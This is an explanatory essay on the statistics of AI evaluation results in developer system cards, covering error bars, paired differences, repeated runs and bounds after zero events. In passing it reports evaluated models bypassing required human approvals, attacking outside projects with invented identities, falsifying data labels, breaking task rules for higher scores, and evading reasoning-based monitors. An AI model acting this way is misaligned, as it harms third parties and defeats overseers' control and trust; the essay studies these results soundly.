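The second factor accounts for drawing from a finite list: if *m* equals *N*, every subsample is the full list and nothing varies. With *m* = 0.8*N*, the expression becomes

( *S*² / 0.8*N* ) × 0.2 = ¼ × *S*² / *N*.

A quarter of the variance is half the standard error, so the spread of the refits has to be doubled. Subsamples of 50% would have given the right width without correction.

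Doubling the distances from 161.98 to the two ends of Anthropic's interval gives a range of about 154 to 176. This range is rough because the index isn't an average. The factor of two holds approximately for any estimate that changes smoothly as benchmarks are added or removed, as a fitted ability score usually does. It is less reliable if a few hard benchmarks largely determine a top model's score. The published interval extends 7.0 points above the estimate but only 3.8 below, which suggests that the index doesn't behave like a simple average near the top of the scale. Also, with only 100 refits, two or three extreme results determine each end of the interval. Still, if the benchmarks are a sample of possible benchmarks, the published interval is fairly clearly too narrow.

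But the same interval may be too wide for comparing models. Opus 5 scores 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11) and Mythos 5 scores 159.46 (156.30 to 165.46). In all three intervals, the upper part is about 1.9 times as long as the lower, plausibly because some subsamples stretch the whole scale away from its anchor at 130 and move all the strong models up together. That shared movement widens each model's interval without changing their order much. Anthropic could separate the shared movement from changes in the gap between models by publishing the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 in each refit. With only the separate intervals, a reader can't tell whether a lead of 1.25 points is real or due to chance.

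### Overlapping bars and paired comparisons

Many readers compare models by checking whether their error bars overlap. This works badly because independent uncertainties add as squares. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their 95% bars just touch when the gap between the scores is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 times the standard error of one score. The standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one score, so the gap is 2.8 of its own standard errors. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, as Arawjo also points out. Bars showing one standard error have the opposite problem, because they can make a difference look more certain than it is. When they just touch, the gap is only 1.4 of its own standard errors, which would happen by chance about 16% of the time.

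The harmful-request scores illustrate this. If "±" meant one standard error, the 95% intervals would run from 93.2% to 96.1% for Fable 5.1 and from 96.0% to 96.7% for Opus 5. The intervals would overlap slightly, but the gap between the scores would still be 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant by the conventional test.

When two models answer the same questions, looking only at their separate intervals also wastes information. Some questions are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out when each question is compared with itself. Miller gives the standard error of the paired difference, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions:

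√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 *r* SE_A SE_B )

For answers marked right or wrong, the comparison depends on the questions where the models disagree. If model A alone is right on *b* questions and model B alone is right on *c*, the difference in scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ) / *n*.

Suppose one model scores 70% on a 100-question test and a second scores 76%. If the scores are treated as independent, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the result is inconclusive. But if the second model answered the same 70 questions correctly plus six more, the standard error falls to 2.4 points and the difference is 2.5 standard errors. If it instead answered 18 questions that the first model missed, but missed 12 that the first answered correctly, the standard error is 5.4 points and the result is inconclusive. The overall scores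 are the same in each case, so only question-level results can distinguish them.

The normal approximation can also be inaccurate here because the numbers are small. If the models were equally good, each of the six disagreements would be equally likely to favour either model, and all six would favour the same one 3.1% of the time. The normal approximation puts this figure too low, at about 1.1%. In their simulations of paired tests, Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that the usual intervals for the difference were too narrow when there were few questions.

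Miller encourages developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever they report on two or more models. This requires no extra testing. It also reveals none of the questions, which matters for biological and cyber tests.

### "Not statistically significant" and "roughly equivalent"

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with disallowed requests that combine text and images. It reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". In the text, OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, a confidence interval or the name of the significance test. The phrase means that chance could plausibly explain the drop, and on a small test chance can explain even a large drop. If about 95% of responses were safe and each model was tested on 100 separate prompts, a drop of 6 percentage points would still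 not be significant. With 1,000 prompts, a drop would be significant above about 2 points. OpenAI also mentions significance only for the result that got worse, so readers can't tell whether the improvements are significant.

A reader needs the size of the drop, its 95% interval and the number of prompts. It would also help to know how large a drop the test could have detected. Miller gives a formula for this:

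*n* = ( 1.96 + 0.84 )² × *V* / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, *V* is the variance of the difference on a single question, and the two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 3-point difference, he calculates that 969 questions are needed, and he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. He uses *V* = 1/9 by mistake. He assumes that each model's scores have variance 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, which gives *V* = 1/12 and about 730 questions. But he also assumes that the scores include no randomness from the models' answers. If each model answers each question once and is marked right or wrong, his other assumptions give about 3,600 questions. Tests of 100 or 300 prompts, which are common in system cards, will miss most differences of this size.

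"Roughly equivalent" is a stronger claim than "not significant" because it means any difference is small. Anthropic uses the phrase for the share of OSS-Fuzz trials in which a model found at least one vulnerability: 78.7% for Mythos 5.1, 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. If each model tried each of the roughly 830 starting points once, and the trials were independent, Mythos 5.1 could be anywhere from 5.2 points worse than Mythos 5 to 2.6 points better. A paired comparison would probably narrow that range, but accounting for the starting points coming from only 228 projects would widen it. To support "equivalent", Anthropic would have to name the largest difference it considers unimportant and show that the whole range lies within that limit. On these assumptions, the range fits within a limit of 6 points but not 2.

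Anthropic is less cautious about the top scores on the same test, where Mythos 5.1 succeeded on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. It calls Mythos 5.1's result a step up in capability from both earlier models. The lead over Opus 5 is convincing, because two equally able models would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 4 less than 1% of the time. The lead over Mythos 5 is much weaker evidence, because they would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 13 58% of the time. Even if Mythos 5.1 had succeeded on all 13 of Mythos 5's targets and four more, equally able models that differed on four targets would have all four go the same way 12.5% of the time. Mythos 5.1 may well be better than Mythos 5 at building exploits, as its Firefox results suggest, but these counts are little further evidence of it.

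Statistical significance is also a poor measure of importance, because a large enough sample will make almost any difference significant. It helps to look at the size of a difference before worrying about it. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it, and calls this a clear bias, but the difference is 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

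### Many comparisons in one card

Several tables in the Fable 5.1 card show the best score in bold, with a note that the bolding ignores the margin of error. In a test of malicious coding requests, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both refused 90.7% and Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3%. The test used 61 prompts with ten attempts at each, so the difference is two refusals out of 610.

The more comparisons a card makes, the more differences will look meaningful by chance. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one AI model puts another through simulated scenarios and a third scores the transcripts. The results cover 60 measures, from fraud to warmth, each with a 95% interval. If Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were identical, about three of the 60 differences between them would still pass a 5% test. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 as well would bring the total to 180 comparisons, with about nine false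 differences if all four models were identical. Because the same transcripts produce all the scores, false differences would tend to occur in groups. For example, a model might appear slightly worse on several related kinds of misuse at once.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 60 measures, a difference would have to reach about 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. This is strict, especially for related measures, and would miss some real changes. In a safety audit, missing a real deterioration may be worse than investigating a false one, which is a reason to keep the looser 1.96 standard for raising concerns, but it is harder to defend for announcing improvements. Anthropic doesn't mention a correction in the audit section.

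Without one, a reader can give more weight to measures that clearly had a special role from the start, such as the audit's overall score for misaligned behaviour, on which Mythos 5.1 does slightly worse than Opus 5. The finding that Mythos 5.1 is less warm than Mythos 5 is more likely to be a chance result, because warmth is one of ten character traits that could have moved either way. Evidence from outside the audit also helps if it concerns the same comparison. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 bypassed required human approvals slightly more than Opus 5, and Anthropic also caught it working around such controls when monitoring internal use. This confirms that the behaviour occurs in real work, but Anthropic gives no matching rate for Opus 5, so the claim that it is more common in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5 still depends on the audit.

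## Checking how much a result changes from run to run

A model that takes the same test twice rarely gets the same score. Developers can measure this variation by repeating the test, and most capability scores in the Fable 5.1 card are averages over several attempts at each task. But averaging reduces only the uncertainty that comes from this variation, which on many tests is the smaller part of the uncertainty in a score.

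### When repeats help and when only more items do

The earlier formula for clustered trials splits the variance of a score into a part from differences between items and a part from the model's inconsistency on the same item. Let *B*, for "between", be the variance of the model's true success rate across items, and let *W*, for "within", be the average variance of its attempts at one item. If *n* now stands for the number of items and *K* for the number of attempts at each, the formula becomes

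variance of the score = *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nK*)

More attempts shrink only the *W* term, while more items shrink both terms. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, *B* and *W* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. A reader can therefore work out *B* and *W* from the score and a standard error that allows for differences between items.

For example, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 52.6% of its 700 attempts at Terminal-Bench-Science, ten at each of 70 tasks from scientific research. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models it tested. It explains that a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. If the standard error for Fable 5.1 is 4.5 points, *B* is about 0.13 and *W* about 0.12. The table shows the standard errors, in points, that these values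 would give for other designs, alongside those for an invented test whose tasks are all about equally hard.

| Design | Total attempts | Uneven tasks (*B* = 0.13, *W* = 0.12) | Similar tasks (*B* = 0.01, *W* = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tasks, 1 attempt each | 70 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 70 tasks, 10 attempts each | 700 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 70 tasks, 100 attempts each | 7,000 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 140 tasks, 5 attempts each | 700 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
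| 700 tasks, 1 attempt each | 700 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

With uneven tasks, going from 10 attempts per task to 100 requires ten times as many attempts and barely reduces the error. Ten attempts at each of 70 tasks are nearly as informative as 700 separate tasks if the tasks are similar. The ratio *W*/*B* is a rough guide to how many attempts per task are useful. Once the number of attempts per task reaches this ratio, the two terms are equal, and no number of further attempts could remove more than half of the remaining variance. The ratio is about 1 for the uneven tasks and 24 for the similar ones.

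Anthropic contrasts Terminal-Bench-Science with Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it reports a standard error of only 1.6 to 2 points from 66 tasks with 10 or 15 attempts each. The formula gives almost exactly those figures if *B* is zero, which would mean that all 66 tasks were equally hard for a given model. That is implausible for tasks that range from formal proofs to computer-aided design. More likely, Anthropic treated the attempts as independent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and grouped them by task on Terminal-Bench-Science. If *B* were 0.13 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as well, the standard error would be between 4 and 5 points, and a task-by-task comparison would be needed to support Mythos 5.1's 8.6-point lead over Opus 5.

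### How much agent scores vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement of run-to-run variation, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using two scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and passes the results back to it) and two randomness settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

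The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, and for ten runs it is typically about three standard deviations. The standard deviation, which was 0.7 to 1.8 points with a median of 1.5, is a better guide to how much a single score might vary. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, a team would need about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These run counts are for comparing agents on the same 500 tasks, so they don't account for *B*.

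Results still varied with the "temperature" set to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most probable next word. Small numerical differences in how the hardware processes a request can change a word, and every later step depends on the earlier ones. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed slightly in phrasing. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

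These models were weaker than the current best ones, but a frontier model varied by a similar amount. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on 50 desktop-computer tasks and got 90.8% ± 1.8%. Astra at its highest tested effort and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 91.6% on the same tasks, only 0.8 points higher, a lead that another run could easily reverse.

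An average can be steady even when results on individual tasks vary. The coding benchmark *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one agent's score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index over five runs. The agent passed 15 of 32 test scenarios every time and failed one every time, but its result on the other 16 changed between runs. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, the overall scores of eight agents had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, and the order of the agents changed little, but an agent's result on a single task varied by 7 to 13 points on average.

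When an evaluation has only one task, differences between runs can't average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The standard deviation across runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107 on the accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimate that it would take 39 to 113 runs of each to separate the agents reliably.

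### Eight attempts at one task

The RNA design test in the Fable 5.1 card also consists of a single task. A model receives measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the scores of others, and designs new sequences that should score higher. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts and plots each attempt as a point, with a line for the mean, which is more detail than it gives for most tests. But on the charts of design scores, it leaves out the points for attempts that scored below the median human participant.

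A reader who counts six points can infer that two attempts fell below that line, but not how far below. Suppose the six visible attempts score between 0.80 and 0.90, and the two hidden ones score 0.30 and 0.20. The visible points have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so the model looks dependable. For all eight, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Anthropic doesn't state in the text whether its mean lines include the hidden attempts. It reports that Mythos 5.1's design scores varied slightly less between runs than those of Mythos 5 and Opus 5, but a reader can't check this from points that omit the worst runs. A separate chart gives each model's full range, which may include the lowest score but doesn't show how many attempts failed.

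The omission matters less here than it would in a test of reliability, because someone designing sequences could discard the failures and keep the best result. The larger limitation is that there is only one design task (*n* = 1), so even eight hundred attempts at it would give no information about a different one.

Anthropic notes that one Mythos 5.1 attempt beat the best of 57 human participants on both prediction measures. But the model made eight attempts, so even if it were exactly as good as the participants, it would have the highest of the 65 scores on a given measure 12% of the time. The model's typical prediction score, which was above the 90th percentile of the human scores, is much better evidence of its skill than its single best attempt.

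For an automated test of Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyber misuse, Anthropic now uses eight runs per model "for tighter error bars and reproducibility". An attacker model can send up to 400 requests to the protected model, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Using eight runs instead of one divides the *W* term by eight, which makes that part of the standard error 2.8 times smaller. The extra runs don't measure how the safeguards would hold up against a different attacker. In the same update, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded one of the graders. It then reran the test on the three older models it compares with Fable 5.1, because their old scores came from, in effect, a different test.

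### Mean, best run and success within several attempts

Anthropic summarizes repeated attempts in three ways on Toolathlon, a test of 108 office and web tasks. It ran each model three times and reports the mean success rate, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, and the share that it solved every time. The last column here gives the number of tasks that the model solved in some runs but not others, calculated from those two shares and the total number of tasks.

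| Model | Mean | At least once in three | All three times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 9 |
| Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% | 15 |
| Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% | 18 |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 20 |

The mean is the chance that a single attempt works, which matters to someone who asks once. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, written pass@*k*, matters to someone who can keep trying and recognize a success, such as an attacker testing an exploit on their own machine. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed, written pass^*k*, matters to someone who leaves an agent to work unattended. Of these models, Opus 4.8 is the most likely to solve a task at least once and Fable 5.1 is the least likely, but Fable 5.1 is slightly more likely than Opus 4.8 to solve a task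 every time.

*W* can also be estimated from the column of mixed results. With three attempts, a mixed task contributes 1/3 to the estimate and any other task contributes nothing. For Fable 5.1, *W* is therefore (9/108)/3, or about 0.028, and the standard deviation of a single run is √(0.028/108), or 1.6 points. For Opus 5 it is 2.1 points. Opus 5's lead of 2.8 points in the three-run means is about 1.8 standard errors, so a repeat could plausibly erase it. Part of the lead may also come from the set-up, because Anthropic turned on safety classifiers only for Fable 5.1 and counted the four attempts the classifiers stopped as failures.

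A developer that has run each task more than *k* times can use all the attempts to estimate these rates. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard method. If a model solved a task in *c* of *m* attempts, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, then for that task

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

and the score is the average over tasks. For a task with 4 successes in 10 attempts, the mean is 40%, the chance of at least one success in three is 83%, and the chance of three in three is 3%. The gap between the last two figures can be large for a whole test as well. One agent in the study had a mean of 34.4%, but it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% every time. Had every task been equally hard, these figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%, so even this erratic agent found some tasks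 consistently easy and others consistently out of reach.

Pass@*k* is less meaningful when a failed attempt has consequences. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a frontier model's successful clicks and keystrokes, then replayed them with a script that never looked at the screen. On two benchmarks that always start from the same state, the script outscored the model, by 71.1% to 70.6% on OSWorld and 41.5% to 32.7% on MobileWorld. On their own benchmark, which varies the starting state, the model scored 45.7% and the script 6.9%. They prove that if a test behaves identically each time, such a script's expected score equals the model's pass@*k*. A real inbox doesn't reset after an agent sends the wrong email, so they argue that computer-use tests should report the success rate of a single attempt.

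The best run is the highest score among several runs, and it tends to rise with the number of runs even if the model stays the same. In a task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, models from two developers had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them, Qwen, scored only 0.10 on another run. A run can also score highest because it broke the rules. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding those 10 lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the differences between the averages. After rejecting such runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that choosing the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program. Choosing the best of a few runs is therefore sensible when using an agent to do work, but it is a poor way to rank agents.

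### Changes that repeats miss

Repeating a run shows only the variation caused by things that differ between runs. If every run uses the same faulty setting, the results will be consistent but wrong.

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because the original evaluation was misconfigured. Repeating the misconfigured test would have made the wrong scores look more precise. The corrected score on the version for clinicians is 64.7, which is 4.2 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's change log omits the old scores and what was misconfigured, so readers can't tell how large the error was.

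The scoring rule can also change a model's rank. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for answer length because longer answers can collect more points. On the main version of the benchmark, Astra ranks first of five models with the adjustment, at 58.3, and third without it, at 56.9. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the adjustment, but repeating the test would not show how much the ranking depends on it.

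Anthropic's update to its virology question test, which reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, is harder to interpret. Opus 5 led by 3 points before the update, and Mythos 5 led by 4 points after it, a swing of 7 points. Whether chance could explain the swing depends on the number of attempts behind each score, *N*, which Anthropic doesn't give in the text. The swing is calculated from four scores, each with a variance of at most about 0.245/*N* if the attempts are independent and use the same questions, so 7 points is within the 95% margin only if *N* is below about 770. With more attempts than that, the new version probably changed the two models' performance in different ways. Anthropic could find out by running both models several times on both versions.

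Other parts of the set-up can move a score by more than the gap between two models:

- **The snapshot.** A developer saves many versions of a model during training and may update it after release. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.
- **The scaffold and inputs.** Mythos 5 scored 67.1% on OfficeQA Pro, a test on old US Treasury documents, when Anthropic supplied the documents as text. Databricks, which created the test, supplied them as images and measured 57.9% for Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards. Fable 5.1's lead over Mythos 5 in Anthropic's version is 1.9 points.
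- **The grader.** On DRACO, a test of research reports, the choice of grading model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though it leaves the order of the systems unchanged. Anthropic replaced the original grader, which is no longer available, and averages five gradings of each report. This reduces the grader's randomness, but not any tendency to be too strict or too lenient.

A reader who compares scores from two cards should therefore check for these changes before looking at the error bars. The comparison is safest when the developer has rerun the older model under the new conditions, as Anthropic did for the safeguards test.

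### When repeats cost too much

The usual objection to repeated runs is that they take too much time and money. The strongest models can work for close to 20 hours on each task in FrontierSWE, a set of 34 very long engineering tasks, so five attempts at every task could take about 3,400 hours of agent time for one model. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of evaluating GPT-5.4 once on another long benchmark at about $4,000. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that the expense is a problem, especially for universities, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the end.

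A developer can also run the whole test once and then repeat only a random sample of the items. To estimate *W*, it finds the share of repeated items whose result changed and halves it. For example, repeating 100 of 500 items takes a fifth as many runs as repeating them all. If the result changes on 20 of the 100, *W* is about 0.10, and the standard deviation of a full run's score is about √(0.10/500), or 1.4 percentage points.

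A single run on many items gives a sound interval if the items are independent, because its ordinary standard error already includes both *B* and *W*. It is also enough to establish a large difference. Anthropic reports a single run for each model on GMMLU, an exam in 42 languages, where Fable 5.1 scored 94.0%, Fable 5 scored 93.6% and Sonnet 5 scored 89.0%. If the answers are independent, about 240 answers per model would be enough to make Fable 5.1's 5-point lead over Sonnet 5 significant, but its 0.4-point lead over Fable 5 would need about 28,000.

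If the grader is right, a single success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions tested, but not how often it would succeed. For a dangerous task, the success rate may matter as much as the ability.

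## Judging zeros and rare events

No number of failed attempts proves that a model can't do something, so readers can easily conclude too much from a reported zero. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks, GPT-6 Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of tasks when it had no instructions on asking for approval, and in 0.3% when it had them. The instructions probably didn't make Astra more dangerous. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks in the text, but if each figure comes from about 300, then 0.3% is one disruption. A model with a true rate of 0.3% would cause no disruptions in 300 tasks 41% of the time.

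### How high the rate could be after a clean run

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the same formula as the exact upper bound after zero events. For small *p*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 patients. For *n* = 10, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

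To show with 95% confidence that an event's rate is at most 1%, a developer needs 299 trials with no events, because *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials. These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is on one side. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, and its upper limit after *n* trials with no events is about 3.7/*n*.

A clean run, meaning a test with no failures, can be strong or weak evidence depending on how rare the failure is. Kaur works this out for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests. A model that answers 1% of such prompts harmfully has only a 0.5% chance of a clean run, and a clean run multiplies the odds that a model's rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of a clean run is 59%. A clean run then barely helps to distinguish that rate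 from 0.05%, because it multiplies the odds of the lower rate by only 1.3.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. If 500 clean trials consist of 20 attempts at each of 25 scenarios, the bound is 0.6% when the attempts are independent, but 11% when all attempts at a scenario have the same outcome. Kaur recommends publishing the exact bound for the actual counts alongside a second bound from a model that allows for clustering. When a human expert adapts each prompt to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole session as one trial, so a session of a hundred failed prompts counts as one clean trial.

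### Testing whether a capability is absent

Developers often want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, or does it too rarely to matter. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming that the model's true success rate is at least some safety threshold *p*₀. If the model succeeds in so few of *n* independent trials that this assumption becomes implausible, the evaluator concludes that the rate is below *p*₀. "Absent" therefore means rarer than a threshold that someone must choose before the test.

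If the threshold is 1% and the test allows no successes, it needs 299 trials, as calculated earlier. But such a test can be too strict. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in 299 trials 26% of the time, and so fail. A test of 473 trials that allows one success has the same 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold, and it correctly clears the 0.1% model 92% of the time.

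Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, which checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator picks a lower rate *p*₁ to compare with *p*₀, and after *k* successes in *n* trials calculates

*L* = *k* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*n* − *k*) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

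Each clean trial raises *L* a little and each success lowers it a lot. The test ends in favour of the lower rate when *L* reaches ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the accepted chance of clearing a model at the threshold and β the accepted chance of failing to clear one at the lower rate. With *p*₀ = 1%, *p*₁ = 0.1%, α = 5% and β = 20%, an evaluator can stop after 307 clean trials. The shortest fixed test that meets the same standards has 473 trials, so a clean run saves 35% of the trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has released a tool with a similar purpose, optstop, which it says stops an evaluation where the estimates are already precise or stable enough. Evaluators have to set the stopping rule before testing, because an evaluator who stops when the results look good will clear too many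 models.

An evaluator who tests many capabilities is also more likely to clear one wrongly by chance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two corrections for this, Bonferroni's and a less strict one by Simes. With Bonferroni's correction and ten capabilities, an evaluator would need 528 clean trials per capability, rather than 299, to conclude that its rate is below 1%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims. This makes the evidence weaker, but the models may still lack the capabilities. The tests also don't check how the trials were run, so a model can pass and still have the capability if the trials aren't independent or if poor elicitation keeps it from succeeding.

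### Small counts and unequal samples

Once a test has produced an event, 3/*n* no longer applies, and the Wilson interval is a good replacement. Solving its defining inequality for *x* events in *n* trials gives

( *x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 √( *x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96 ) ) / ( *n* + 3.84 )

The added constants matter most when *x* is small. For 2 events in 500 trials, the usual formula gives a range of −0.2% to 1.0%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4%.

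That count comes from UK AISI's tests of Astra, which OpenAI summarizes in its card. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the challenge, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and counted the runs in which it falsified data labels. OpenAI's text gives no intervals for either set of results, so the intervals below are calculated from its counts, assuming the runs are independent.

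| Test | Model and condition | Events | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, attacks outside the task | Astra, instructions silent on internet use | 60 of 499 | 12.0% | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| UK AISI, attacks outside the task | Astra, internet use more explicitly forbidden | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Apollo, false labels | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 | 36% | 27% to 46% |
| Apollo, false labels | Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.11% to 0.27% |
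| Apollo, false labels | Astra, told of the harm from bad data | 0 of 20,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.015% (one-sided) |

In UK AISI's test, the clearer instructions cut the attack rate by a factor of 30, but two events are too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% range is about 7 to 120, and it would be wider if the samples came from a small number of challenges.

Apollo ran Astra a hundred times as often as Sol. The unequal numbers of runs don't bias the comparison, and Astra needed more runs because it rarely falsified labels. At a rate of 0.17%, a hundred runs of Astra would have produced no false labels 84% of the time, leaving Apollo with a zero and an upper bound of 3%. Sol falsified labels so often that a hundred runs were enough.

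The unequal samples do affect which model limits the precision. Nearly all the uncertainty in the percentage-point difference between the models comes from Sol's 100 runs. Most of the uncertainty in the ratio of their rates comes from Astra, despite its 10,000 runs, because the precision of a ratio of rare events depends mainly on the number of events, and Astra had only 17. Sol falsified labels at about 210 times Astra's rate, with a range of roughly 120 to 360.

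The prompt in the control runs explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. If the explanation had made no difference, about 34 of the 20,000 control runs should have contained false labels. None of the 17 falsifications occurred in the control runs, which, by the zero-event formula, implies that the explanation cut the rate by at least 90%. This is strong evidence about the explanation's effect in this task, but all 30,000 runs used the same task, so the intervals apply only to it.

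### 34 serious flags against 73

OpenAI's deployment simulation is closer to ordinary use. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and removed the last turn of each conversation. Astra and Sol each wrote a new one, while another model simulated the responses from software tools. A monitoring model then rated the results for misaligned behaviour. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher, which OpenAI reports as 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

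For two independent counts of rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is √(1/34 + 1/73), or 0.21, which gives a 95% interval of 30% to 69% for the reduction. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a thousand, so the improvement under the monitor's definition is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Because both models did the same tasks, OpenAI could calculate the interval more accurately. Let *m* be the number of tasks on which both models received a serious flag. The standard error becomes

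√( (34 + 73 − 2*m*) / (34 × 73) )

With no shared flags, this equals the independent calculation. If 17 tasks were flagged for both models, the range would be 35% to 67%. If all 34 of Astra's flags were on tasks also flagged for Sol, it would be 40% to 64%. OpenAI doesn't give *m* in the text. A list of flagged tasks, even without their content, would also show whether the flags came from many projects or a few.

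The monitor is a larger concern than the missing pairs. It relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases but only 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be 30%. For there to be no reduction, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch Astra's serious cases as Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting data, but the interval doesn't account for the possibility.

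Lower-severity flags appeared on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, which makes them 30% less common for Astra. With so many tasks, chance can't explain the difference. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless describes the flags as almost equally common in the two models.

Neither model received a severity-4 flag, which would mean that an action was part of a broader misaligned plan. Zero flags in 54,218 tasks gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000, so a million similar tasks could still produce about 55 such actions. This bound assumes that the monitor would catch every one.

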